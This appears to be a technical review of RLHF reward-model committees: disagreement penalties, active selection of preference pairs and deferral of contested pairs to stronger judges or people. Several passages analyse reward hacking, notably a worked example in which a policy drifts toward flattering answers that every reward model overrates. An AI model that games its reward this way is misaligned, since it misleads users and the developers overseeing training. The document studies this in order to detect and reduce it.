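A disagreement penalty can't detect errors that all the reward models share, so an answer that every model overrates by the same amount keeps its full score. Training makes this worse because it pushes the policy towards high-scoring answers, and the penalty lowers the scores of competing answers that the models disagree about.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, a paper from Apple, show how quickly such an error can grow. Under a drift penalty of λ, the best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

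starting probability × e^(score/λ).

Overrating an answer by one point therefore multiplies its weight by e^(1/λ), which is about 2.7 for λ = 1, 7.4 for λ = 0.5 and 22,000 for λ = 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that enlarging a committee brings the policy closer to the one that the members' expected score would produce. If the members share a bias, the policy converges to one that reflects it.

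In an invented example, a policy can write an honest answer, a contested answer or a flattering answer that every reward model overrates. The table shows how often the best possible policy would write each one when the reward is the mean score, and when it is the mean minus a penalty of 0.1 times the variance.

| Answer | Scores | Start | Mean, λ = 1 | Penalised, λ = 1 | Mean, λ = 0.5 | Penalised, λ = 0.5 |
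|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 6, 6, 5 | 90% | 76% | 86% | 39% | 44% |
| Contested | 9, 9, 1 | 9% | 15% | 4% | 15% | 1% |
| Flattering | 8, 8, 8 | 1% | 9% | 10% | 46% | 55% |

Penalising disagreement mostly works with the stronger drift penalty. It cuts contested answers from 15 to 4 per cent, and honest answers replace most of them. With the weaker drift penalty, it nearly eliminates contested answers, but more than half of the policy's answers are now flattery.

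A developer who monitored only disagreement would think this last policy was the safest. The average variance of the scores falls from 1.48 at the start to 0.24 because the reward models agree completely about the flattery. The small rise in variance that Coste and colleagues measured under their penalty is therefore reassuring only because the gold score also improved.

### When caution goes too far

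Answer A, with scores of 9, 9 and 1, gets the same penalty whether it is a wrong answer that two reward models overrated or an excellent answer of an unfamiliar kind, such as a short proof that only two of the models scored correctly.

With w = 0.5, the value that worked best for Coste and colleagues in best-of-n, A's reward would be −0.78. An answer that all three models score at 0 would get a higher reward. A very large penalty therefore favours answers the committee agrees about, whether or not they are good. Reward models tend to agree most about familiar answers, so the policy would stay close to what it already writes and gain little from training. The minimum has no weight to adjust, but it becomes more conservative as the committee grows. If the members' errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the lowest of five scores is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the true quality,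 and the lowest of twenty is 1.9 below.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pessimism's Paradox* that caution early in training can increase reward hacking later. They first trained Qwen3-14B on preference pairs with three strengths of drift penalty, then trained each version further against a committee of three small reward models. Their measure of hacking damage rose from 31 to 43 to 146 as the drift penalty in the first stage increased.

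This is weak evidence. Three results in random order would rise steadily one time in six. The measure is meant to show how far the reward models' scores exceed true accuracy, but that gap was negative for most of the training, and in the least cautious version it fell as low as −3 million. The strength of the first penalty also helped set the drift penalty in the second stage, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Sahoo and colleagues attribute the damage to a loss of variety in the cautious policies' answers, but the variety they measured before the second stage was almost identical for all three. The experiment also concerns the drift penalty, not a penalty for disagreement.

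### Small penalties, new committees and new labels

The easiest way to avoid over-caution is to keep both penalties small. Coste and colleagues got good results from a modest disagreement penalty with a drift penalty of 0.01. But small penalties don't help with errors that the reward models share, and the flattery example shows that a weak drift penalty makes those errors worse. A developer who relaxes the drift penalty because a committee seems to make that safe is assuming that its members make different errors.

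Developers can also replace the committee during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* stresses that developers first estimate the reward from data and then optimise it adaptively, so the policy's answers change in response to the reward model's errors. Afrin and Shihab extend their guarantees to searches that adapt in this way, but only if the committee's errors stay equally small given everything the search has found so far. They say this condition can fail when a policy trains against the committee. New members can restore some protection against exploits of the old ones, but if they come from the same base model and labels, they will probably overrate flattery too.

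New human labels on the policy's own answers can correct a shared error if the labellers don't make it too. The labels are much more informative after some training, because overoptimisation makes the error common and therefore easy to find. In the flattery example, only 1 per cent of the starting policy's answers are flattering, so a labeller who reads five has about a 5 per cent chance of seeing a flattering one. After training with both penalties at λ = 0.5, that chance is about 98 per cent. The labeller has to read randomly chosen answers, however, because the committee doesn't disagree about the flattering ones.

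Coste and colleagues collected all their labels before training and left open whether committees would help as much if the developer kept retraining them on new labels. Frequent new labels might make the penalty less necessary by correcting many of the errors it guards against. But the penalty could also keep each round of labels useful for longer by slowing the policy's move towards answers that the reward models misjudge.

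### What happens to contested answers

For oversight, the main drawback of penalising disagreement is that nobody finds out which reward model was right. With w = 0.1, answer A loses 1.42 points whether two models overrated it or one underrated it. The policy becomes less likely to write answer A, and whichever models misjudged it stay in the committee and go on making the same mistake on other answers.

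Evidence of disagreement also becomes scarcer as training continues. In the example with λ = 0.5, contested answers fall from 9 per cent of the policy's output to 1 per cent. A developer who wants people to examine these disagreements should save contested answers from early in training, along with each reward model's score.

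## Using disagreement to choose which pairs people label

A developer who has saved contested answers can pay people to judge them and retrain the reward models on the new labels. Gleave and Irving calculate in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that 100,000 comparisons, at five minutes each, would take one person more than four years of full-time work. Researchers have tried to reduce this work by asking people to label only the pairs they expect to improve the reward model most, often those on which a committee disagrees. Some report needing 90 per cent fewer labels than with randomly chosen pairs, but others report no reduction.

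### Finding a cut-off on a line

Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) introduced the idea in *Query by Committee*. Their method keeps every hypothesis that fits the labels so far, draws a committee from them at random, and selects for labeling the example on which the committee splits most evenly. Whichever label comes back rules out about half of the remaining hypotheses.

Suppose the task is to find an unknown cut-off between 0 and 1, and a person can say whether any given number is above or below it. If the person is asked about 20 random numbers, the gap between the nearest numbers on either side of the cut-off is on average 2/22, or about 0.09. If each question is instead about the midpoint of the remaining gap, each answer halves the gap, so after 20 answers it is 1/2²⁰ wide, or about a millionth.

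Most random numbers fall outside the gap, where the answer is already certain. After n labels, the chance that the next number falls inside is 2/(n + 2), so each new random label is less likely to help. Seung and colleagues found the same contrast in two simple problems. With committee queries, the information from each label stayed above zero and the error fell exponentially, but with random queries the information approached zero and the error fell much more slowly.

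A committee of two can be enough. *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1992) analyses a version in which unlabelled examples arrive at random and the method selects for labelling only those on which the two members disagree. On the line, the members are two cut-offs drawn at random from the gap, and the method selects a number between them. Each label leaves 60 per cent of the gap on average, so 20 labels leave about 0.00004 of the original gap. That is wider than exact halving would leave, but about 2,500 times narrower than random choice would leave.

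The method needs fewer labels but more unlabelled examples. When the gap is 0.001 wide, only about one random number in 3,000 falls between the two members. For reward models, the policy can generate as many new answers as the developer wants, but the committee has to score them all.

### Which assumptions reward models break

This method achieves its exponential gain only if people never make mistakes. If they get one question in four wrong, the chance of 20 correct answers in a row is 0.3 per cent, and a single wrong answer makes the method discard the true cut-off. A more careful method lowers the probability of hypotheses that conflict with an answer instead of discarding them. The error still falls exponentially, but each label provides at most 0.19 bits of information instead of 1, so narrowing the gap to a millionth takes at least 100 labels instead of 20.

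But people err most often on close pairs, and a method that looks for doubtful pairs will select many of them. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a margin of 0.1 means people prefer the better answer only 52.5 per cent of the time. Showing which answer they prefer would take about 3,100 labels, by the same calculation that gave 190 for a 60 per cent preference.

The theory also assumes that one of the hypotheses is true. This assumption can fail for a committee of heads on one frozen model, because the heads can't learn anything that their shared representation leaves out, however many labels people provide.

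Finally, the committee has to be a fair sample of the hypotheses that fit the labels, which is doubtful for reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained model. If any cut-off from 0.2 to 0.8 fits the labels but every member puts it near 0.4, the members will agree about a point at 0.7, so the method won't select it for labelling.

### Rules for choosing a pair

The vote split is the simplest rule. If a share p of the committee prefers the first answer, *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* gives the pair a value of p(1 − p), which is highest for an even split. Mutual information also accounts for how confident each member is. A third rule, called infomax in several papers, picks the pair with the largest variance in the members' predicted probabilities.

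These rules select the pairs that reveal the most about the reward, even if the answers are poor. Double Thompson sampling instead searches for the best answer. It draws one committee member at random and takes the answer that member scores highest, then keeps drawing members until one scores a different answer highest. A person then compares the two answers.

In this example, three reward models score four answers to a prompt:

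| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| C | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | −3 | −3 |

Infomax picks C and D because the three models estimate the chance that C is preferred to D at 5, 95 and 95 per cent. But every model scores both answers well below A and B, so the label would only show which of two bad answers is worse. Double Thompson sampling picks A and B. The vote split can't be used to choose between these pairs because it is two to one for both.

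Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, start from the observation that a very uncertain margin can still leave no doubt about which answer is better. If the estimated margin is 5, give or take 4, the first answer is better anywhere in that range. If it is 0.5, give or take 1, either answer could be better. They therefore choose the pair with the highest value of

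uncertainty − |estimated margin|,

which is −1 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second.

They show how many labels this can save when a label on one of d pairs gives no information about the others. If one pair has a small margin ε and the rest have a margin of 1, reducing uncertainty evenly takes about d/ε² labels, while their rule takes about d + 1/ε². Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 10,000 labels against 200 for d = 100 and ε = 0.1. With ε = 0.01, though, about 10,000 of their rule's 10,100 labels would go to one pair on which people split 50.25% to 49.75%, and getting that pair right would hardly improve a policy.

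Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, instead choose questions about the differences in reward that matter most for improving the policy. Their guarantee applies to a simplified model of the problem.

Any of these rules can waste labels when people work in parallel and the developer retrains only after a whole batch. If a committee splits on one pair, it will probably split on close copies of it too, so the 100 most contested pairs may ask much the same question many times. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, choose the pair with the highest value of

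mutual information + β × variety,

where β sets how much variety counts. The variety term is high for a prompt that is unlike most others and has few labelled prompts near it. After each choice, the method updates the count of nearby prompts, which lowers the value of similar pairs without any retraining.

### Early tests on games and summaries

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, used a committee of reward models to choose which pairs of short clips people compared. The clips showed an agent's behaviour in simulated robot tasks and Atari games. The researchers sampled many pairs, had each model predict which clip a person would prefer, and asked people about the pairs on which the predictions varied most. They called this a crude approximation and found that it made performance worse in some tasks. Gleave and Irving count it as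 helping in about three quarters of the tasks.

Vitalab's *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2024), a summary of the paper, reports that the agent performed poorly when all the labels came from the beginning of training. As an agent improves, it starts to behave in ways that the early clips don't cover.

Gleave and Irving extended the method to language models in 2022, using human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Each selection rule could reveal the labels of 4,096 out of 92,858 recorded comparisons. It chose each one from 16 comparisons drawn at random. The committee consisted of copies of a language model with 417 million parameters, each fine-tuned separately.

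Neither of their two committee rules did significantly better than random choice over five runs. One picked the pair with the highest variance, and the other used a simpler form of Thompson sampling. Picking the pair for which a single model's predicted preference was closest to 50% didn't help either. They suggest that this rule mostly picked pairs with very noisy labels.

Gleave and Irving then tested whether the committee's uncertainty tracked its actual error. They trained one model on all the human labels, treated its predictions as the truth, and trained committees on labels drawn from them. The rank correlation between a committee's uncertainty and its error was 0.36 at best. They suspect that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. They also note that a method that could generate new summaries might find more informative pairs than those in the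 dataset.

### Large savings in 2024

Melo and colleagues used the same Reddit data, with a committee of small networks on top of a frozen 7-billion-parameter model. Choosing pairs by mutual information alone again did no better than random choice, and about 30 per cent of the prompts in each batch were duplicates. With the variety term, the committee needed 33 per cent fewer labels than with random choice to predict human preferences equally well. On summaries of news articles, which it hadn't trained on, it needed 68 per cent fewer labels, and mutual information alone also helped. The reduction on the Reddit data was about the same with frozen models of 70 and 140 billion parameters.

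Because the labels came from people, this is some of the best evidence that selection can work. But the researchers measured only how well the committee predicted preferences and left its effect on a policy to future work.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, reports a larger saving. For each prompt, the small Gemini Nano model wrote 100 answers, and a committee of ten small scoring heads chose two of them. A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro labelled the pairs in place of human raters, in batches of 32, and the heads were trained on those labels. The researchers then used each trained reward model to pick the best of 100 answers.

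Double Thompson sampling matched what random pairs achieved with 30,000 labels using only about a tenth as many. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues think this was because it used labels on answers that earlier labels had shown to be poor, like C and D in the example. The best rule without a measure of uncertainty, which favoured high-scoring answers, also did much worse than double Thompson sampling.

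The tenfold figure may be too high. Each reward model trained only on its latest 3,200 labels, so the one using random pairs may have performed worse than it would have if trained on all 30,000 of its labels.

### Results from 2026

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) continued this work with a 9-billion-parameter policy and a committee of 100 heads. The policy generated 16 answers to each prompt, and infomax chose two. In one example, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral", and the lowest was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing.

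With fewer than 20,000 labels, this policy did as well as one trained in the ordinary way on 200,000. But the ordinary policy's labels all came from answers written before training, while the new method collected labels on the policy's current answers and updated both models as it went. Asghari and colleagues also ran this continuous training with randomly chosen pairs, and it still did much better than the ordinary method, so only part of the tenfold reduction in labels comes from disagreement. They also project a thousandfold reduction at a million labels, which assumes that the ordinary method's curve continues from 200,000 labels to a billion.

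*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found much less benefit from disagreement. Thirty open models answered each prompt, a committee chose two of the answers, and a language model judged which was better. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy and a separate reward model on the resulting pairs. The table shows how many percentage points each gained over the starting model, on four benchmarks for the policy and on RewardBench 2 for the reward model.

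| How the pair was chosen | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Infomax | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| One member's favourite, another's least favourite | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| A large Qwen model's answer over a small one's, no labels | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 points for policies and 2 points for reward models as noise. By that standard, infomax was no better than random choice for reward models and worse for policies. Double Thompson sampling, which tended to pick two strong answers that were hard to tell apart, was worse than random choice for both. The best rules for reward models chose pairs with a large expected difference in quality. Committees will usually agree about such pairs, so these rules do almost the opposite of choosing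 pairs they disagree about.

The best policy came from always preferring the large Qwen model's answer, which requires no judgement of the answers. A policy can therefore improve a lot by learning from a stronger model while learning nothing new about what people prefer. The reward-model column is a better measure of what was learned from the labels, and it shows smaller savings. With the best rules, policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs beat those trained on 60,000 random pairs, but reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match the full dataset without selection.

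*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained policies of up to 7 billion parameters on labels from reward models and from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. Its selection rule chose the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, then pairs with a large difference in the policy's own implied reward. The rule did no better than random choice at raising the policy's win rate and took about 20 times as long per training cycle. It did help one small model, Gemma-2B, avoid runs in which general ability collapsed. The rule doesn't use a committee, so the result is stronger evidence against selecting pairs in general than against selecting them by disagreement.

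Zhao and Jun tested their rule on recorded human preferences, training only a scoring layer on a frozen model and choosing pairs in batches of 50. Averaged over 50 runs, the rule produced more accurate reward models than random choice and four other selection rules. Those reward models also did better at picking the best of 8 responses, as measured by two larger reward models, though some of those differences could be chance. In control tasks, *LEMUR* (2026) found that choosing the most uncertain pairs gave only a modest gain over random choice, and that the length of the behaviour shown in each comparison mattered more.

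### Why the results differ

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Pairs to choose from | Labels from | Result against random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | 16 for each label | People | No gain |
| Melo and colleagues, mutual information | The whole pool | People | No gain on Reddit data |
| Melo and colleagues, with variety | The whole pool | People | 33 to 68% fewer labels |
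| Dwaracherla and colleagues, double Thompson | 4,950 for each prompt | Reward model | About 90% fewer labels |
| Melikidze and colleagues, infomax | 435 for each prompt | Language model | No gain for reward models |
| Zhao and Jun | A pool of recorded pairs | People | More accurate reward model |

Choosing from only a few pairs limits the gain, especially when the committee's uncertainty is unreliable. If uncertainty and error both follow bell curves, the most uncertain of 16 pairs will be about 1.8 standard deviations above average in uncertainty. If the correlation between uncertainty and error is 0.36, that pair will be only about 0.6 standard deviations above average in error. But a larger pool is not enough, as Melo and colleagues' result with mutual information alone shows, because it contains more near-duplicates and close calls as well as more informative pairs.

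The committee's members need to disagree where they lack data. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) found that choosing pairs by disagreement beat choosing them at random with an ensemble of networks, but not with dropout. Small heads can work if something keeps them different from one another. Dwaracherla and colleagues penalised each head for moving away from its own random starting weights. Asghari and colleagues added a fixed random network to each head. Training makes the combined scores fit the labels, but the random networks still differ where there are no labels. Gleave and Irving's members differed only in their final layers and their samples of the data.

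The source of the labels may matter most. The savings of about 90 per cent come from simulated raters, while the best result with human labels is 68 per cent, on one dataset. Dwaracherla and colleagues' simulated rater was noisy, giving the same label twice only 62 per cent of the time on average, but it was a single reward model with one set of preferences, and it was also used to judge the results. It came from the same family of models as the committee, so its preferences may have been easier for the committee to learn than those of real people.

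Reporting a small improvement as a saving in labels can also make it sound large. Under the formula that Aouad and colleagues derived, going from 20,000 labels to 200,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 11 per cent, so a method that improves the reward model by that much can be reported as a tenfold saving.

A developer can test whether choosing contested pairs helps on their own task by training one reward model on contested pairs and another on the same number of random pairs, then comparing them on fresh random pairs with human labels. Afrin and Shihab propose also training on pairs with the same average scores as the contested pairs but a different level of disagreement. If these help just as much, the benefit comes from hard examples and not from disagreement. Their design uses the committee's average score as the label, so it can't correct errors that the members share. Their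 pilot so far includes only the comparison with random pairs.

### Labels that no longer represent ordinary use

Labelling only the pairs on which a committee of reward models disagrees can make a model look less accurate than it is. Suppose the committee disagrees on 20 per cent of pairs, and one of its models is right on 60 per cent of those and 90 per cent of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 84 per cent, but a developer who labels only the contested pairs will measure 60 per cent. Training on those labels can also distort the model. Because it can't fit every pair perfectly, it may become more accurate on rare, difficult pairs and less accurate on common ones.

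The developer can correct the measurement if every pair has some known chance of selection. For example, they might label 10 per cent of contested pairs and 1 per cent of agreed ones, chosen at random within each group. From 10,000 pairs, this gives labels for 200 contested pairs and 80 agreed ones. Counting each labelled contested pair 10 times and each labelled agreed pair 100 times again gives an expected accuracy of 84 per cent. The estimate will be less precise than one from 280 pairs chosen at random from the full set, because 80 labelled pairs represent 8,000.

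### Harder questions for people

Contested pairs may be harder for people as well as for reward models. If labellers pick the better answer 75 per cent of the time on ordinary pairs and 60 per cent of the time on contested ones, a label carries up to 0.19 bits of information about which answer is better on an ordinary pair and up to 0.03 bits on a contested one. The contested label can still be more useful, because the committee may already predict the ordinary pair correctly. Mutual information accounts for both effects if the members' probabilities are accurate, but the vote split doesn't.

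Hard pairs probably also take longer to judge. A method that needs 33 per cent fewer labels saves no time if each label takes 50 per cent longer. The language-model experiments here all used recorded, simulated or machine-written labels, so they can't show how much human time selection saves. Pairs that people disagree on because their tastes differ need several labels each, which reduces the saving further.

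### Errors on agreed pairs

Labelling only contested pairs also misses the errors that every member of the ensemble shares. If every member scores flattery too highly, and they all pick the wrong answer on 2 per cent of pairs as a result, those pairs won't be chosen for labelling because the members agree on them.

Labels on pairs that committee members disagree about can still correct the error indirectly. If some of those pairs include a flattering answer and people often reject it, retraining may teach every member to score flattery lower. But the developer can't count on flattery appearing in pairs that the members disagree about for some other reason.

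Labelling some random pairs helps, but a small share may not be enough. With 900 contested pairs and 100 random ones, the developer should expect only about two pairs with the flattery error, and has a 13 per cent chance of getting none. Prompts that invite flattery therefore need a separate sample, as they do when people check pairs the models agree on.

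## Sending contested decisions to a stronger judge or a person

A label that a developer buys for training helps later, when the retrained reward models score other answers better. Deferral settles the current pair, because the judge's verdict replaces the committee's. One human judgement can serve both purposes, but the best pairs for each differ. For example, labelling a pair of answers about a rare drug interaction may do little to improve the reward models on other prompts, but a wrong verdict on it could do harm, so the pair suits deferral better than training.

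### The rule for handing over a decision

In selective prediction, a model gives a verdict when its confidence is above a threshold and abstains otherwise. Learning to defer also accounts for who decides when the model abstains. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) adds the loss from the model's verdicts on the cases it keeps to the loss from the expert's verdicts on the rest. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) suggests defining the expert's loss as a penalty for each mistake plus a fixed penalty for each consultation.

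Suppose a mistake costs L whoever makes it, and asking the judge costs c. Keeping the model's verdict has an expected cost of

model's error rate × L,

and handing the pair over has an expected cost of

judge's error rate × L + c.

Handing over is therefore cheaper when

(model's error rate − judge's error rate) × L > c.

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves that no other rule has a lower expected cost. The rule requires the error rates for the particular pair. Nobody knows these exactly, so every practical method estimates them.

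For example, if a wrong verdict costs £5 and a person's judgement costs £1, the person has to be at least 20 percentage points more accurate than the model to be worth asking.

| Pair | Model wrong | Person wrong | Expected saving | Hand over for £1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar factual question | 40% | 10% | £1.50 | Yes |
| Routine request | 10% | 5% | £0.25 | No |
| Matter of taste, people evenly split | 50% | 50% | £0 | No |

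The model is least certain about the third pair, so a rule based only on its confidence would send that pair to the judge first. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that no other rule does better if the judge is equally accurate on every case. The rule can fail when labels are noisy (as in the third row), when the judge is good at only some cases, or when new cases differ from the training data.

The cost of a mistake is the hardest number to estimate. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) estimates it for content moderation, where a language model decides whether posts break the rules. The paper bases the cost of a mistake on the customers a company loses over undetected errors, and the cost of a review on reviewers' pay. On these figures, a review costs about 64 per cent as much as a mistake, so even a faultless reviewer is worth asking only when the model is more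 than 64 per cent likely to be wrong. The paper's cost formula counts the benefit twice when a reviewer catches an error, which lowers that threshold to 32 per cent.

One wrong verdict from a reward model does almost no harm among the thousands in a training step. But the policy learns from errors that recur, so a repeated mistake can do significant harm if nobody notices the pattern.

### Comparing the three responses

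Suppose three reward models are each right on 80 per cent of preference pairs. All three are right on 68 per cent of pairs, exactly two on 12 per cent, only one on 12 per cent, and none on 8 per cent. The models therefore disagree on 24 per cent of pairs. Suppose also that a person who judges those pairs is right 90 per cent of the time.

One model alone is 80 per cent accurate. A majority vote is no better, at 68 + 12 = 80 per cent. Sending the contested pairs to a person raises accuracy to 68 + 0.9 × 24 = 89.6 per cent. If the person judged the same number of randomly chosen pairs instead, accuracy would be 0.76 × 80 + 0.24 × 90 = 82.4 per cent, so most of the gain comes from sending the contested pairs.

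If the models have the same accuracy but instead make independent errors, all three are right on 51.2 per cent of pairs and all wrong on 0.8 per cent.

| | Errors as above | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 80% | 80% |
| Majority vote | 80% | 89.6% |
| Contested pairs to a person | 89.6% | 94.4% |
| As many random pairs to a person, vote on the rest | 82.4% | 89.8% |
| Share of pairs the person judges | 24% | 48% |
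| Share on which all models are wrong | 8% | 0.8% |

When errors are independent, the vote alone does as well as deferral did in the first case, without a person judging any pairs. Deferral adds 4.8 points, but the person has to judge twice as many pairs as in the first case.

The difference follows from the rule. In the first case, the vote is right on half of the contested pairs, so a person who is right on 90 per cent prevents 0.4 mistakes per judgement. At £5 a mistake, each £1 judgement saves £2. With independent errors, the vote is right on 80 per cent of the contested pairs, so each judgement prevents only 0.1 mistakes and saves £0.50, which is less than it costs.

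In the first case, 10.4 per cent of verdicts are still wrong after deferral, and the models' shared errors account for 8 percentage points of that. Replacing the person with a perfect judge would therefore raise accuracy only to 92 per cent. Gorbett and colleagues measure this limit for two models as the share of the better model's errors on which the other model disagrees. By the same measure, disagreement in this committee exposes 60 per cent of each member's errors, compared with 96 per cent if the errors were independent. Finding the remaining errors requires random checks of pairs on which the models agree.

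### A router for use during training

Xu and colleagues tested deferral inside reinforcement learning in October 2025. Their reward model is a version of Llama-3.1-8B that they trained on 6,766 preference pairs, and its uncertainty grows with a pair's distance from that data. The judge is DeepSeek-R1, a much larger language model that reasons before it answers. One round works like this:

1. The policy writes four answers to a prompt, which make six pairs.
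2. The reward model reads each pair in both orders, and the router averages the two results to cancel any preference for the answer that comes first.
3. If the uncertainty is below a threshold, the router keeps the reward model's margin.
4. If it is above the threshold, DeepSeek-R1 compares the two answers on criteria such as correctness and safety. The router turns its verdict into a margin of 2, −2 or, for a tie, 0.
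5. For each answer, the router averages the margins against the other three answers. The policy becomes more likely to write answers with a positive average and less likely to write those with a negative one.

Suppose the reward model gives an answer margins of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 against three other answers. The average is 0.4, so the policy would learn to write more answers like it. If the reward model is uncertain about the third pair and DeepSeek-R1 prefers the other answer, the third margin becomes −2 and the average falls to −0.4. A single call to the judge can therefore reverse what the policy learns from an answer.

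### What the router gained

Xu and colleagues first tested the router on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two benchmarks with known answers. RM-Bench includes wrong answers written in an attractive style. As a baseline, they sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge. The last two columns give overall accuracy.

| Benchmark | Pairs sent to the judge | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
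|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| | 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| | All | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| | 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| | All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 24 per cent of pairs to the stronger judge gave about two thirds of the gain from sending all of them. RM-Bench needed more calls because the reward model was wrong on nearly a third of that benchmark's pairs.

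RewardBench's safety pairs were an exception. When 42.5 per cent of all pairs were sent, accuracy on safety was 90.0 per cent if those sent were chosen by uncertainty and 91.6 per cent if they were chosen at random. The reward model probably had low uncertainty on many of the safety pairs it got wrong. RM-Bench's safety pairs did not show this problem.

Counting calls slightly overstates the router's advantage over random routing, because DeepSeek-R1 takes longer on uncertain pairs. When 24 per cent of RewardBench pairs were sent to it, the uncertain pairs took 540 seconds and the random ones took 361. The router was still more accurate for the time it took. It reached 89.2 per cent on RewardBench in 245 seconds, while random routing took 541 seconds to reach 89.1 per cent. The time saving was smaller on RM-Bench, where the router reached 76.6 per cent in 2,200 seconds and random routing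 reached 77.1 per cent in 2,615.

The gains shrank when Xu and colleagues trained policies on about 19,000 prompts. The table shows win rates against older GPT-4 models on two benchmarks. The win rates on the second are adjusted for length.

| Pairs sent to the judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 25.4% |
| 6.6%, uncertain | 28.9% | 26.3% |
| 6.4%, random | 26.5% | 25.7% |
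| 9.0%, uncertain | 28.9% | 26.3% |
| 9.3%, random | 27.7% | 25.1% |
| 18.3%, uncertain | 29.8% | 26.5% |
| 17.5%, random | 28.5% | 26.0% |

The router beat random routing in all six comparisons, but the Arena-Hard results have a margin of error of about 2 points, so no single difference there is convincing. Two of the three policies with random calls did worse on Arena-Hard than the policy with none. That may be chance, or mixing the judge's large fixed margins with the reward model's smaller ones may do some harm. There is no policy trained on DeepSeek-R1's verdicts alone, so it's unclear how much better the policy could have become.

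This is good evidence that sending doubtful pairs to a stronger judge works better than sending random ones. It is weaker evidence about committees, because the uncertainty signal measures how far a pair is from one model's training data, not how much several models disagree. The judge is also a language model, so it may share some of the reward model's biases. Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to people as a future step. The run that used the judge most called it 21,363 times. If people made that many comparisons at the five minutes each that Gleave and Irving assumed, the work would take about 1,800 hours, or a year of full-time work for one person.

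### Which disagreements to send

Disagreement between reward models is some evidence of error. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) measured the variance in predicted probabilities across a committee of five reward models on 37,614 pairs. The variance averaged 0.0100 on pairs the committee got wrong and 0.0057 on pairs it got right. Only 9 per cent of pairs had a variance above 0.02, equivalent to a standard deviation above about 14 percentage points, so a developer could send the most contested pairs to a judge without sending many. The correct answers came from a synthetic oracle, so the pattern might be less clear with human labels.

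Disagreement is a weak signal when the models are nearly identical. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compared two copies of a small language model stored at different numerical precision, and sent the 20 per cent of questions on which they differed most to a larger model. This raised accuracy from 49.5 to 54.7 per cent, but sending random questions raised it to 53.0. Skipping the second copy would free enough resources to send the 44 per cent of questions on which the small model's own prediction was least certain, raising accuracy to 59.3 per cent.

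A developer should also try to distinguish disagreement that a judge can settle from disagreement that reflects people's tastes. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) tested this on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people. A language model predicted how the labels would divide, and the study compared rules for choosing a tenth of the items to receive more human labels. Choosing by model uncertainty removed 15.0 units of error, while choosing by total uncertainty, which includes disagreement among people, removed 8.2. Choosing the items with the fewest existing labels removed 14.3, so it is not yet clear that estimating model uncertainty is worth the extra work.

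Lail also found that the model's stated confidence was useless for this purpose. When the model predicted the rolls of weighted dice, its confidence averaged 91 out of 100 with no information about the weights and 15 with a detailed description, although its predictions were far more accurate with the description.

### A test with human reviewers

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) sent doubtful cases to people. The task was to check the facts in 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. A language model with a search engine judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those verdicts that agreed. Paid raters from an online pool judged the same sentences, giving each about five or six ratings.

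The model was right on 87.7 per cent of the sentences, and the raters' majority verdict was right on 80.6 per cent. Using the raters' verdict on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, and the model's on the rest, raised accuracy to 89.3 per cent. Raters who were less accurate than the model overall could still improve its results because they were right on 71.3 per cent of those low-confidence sentences, compared with 60.5 per cent for the model.

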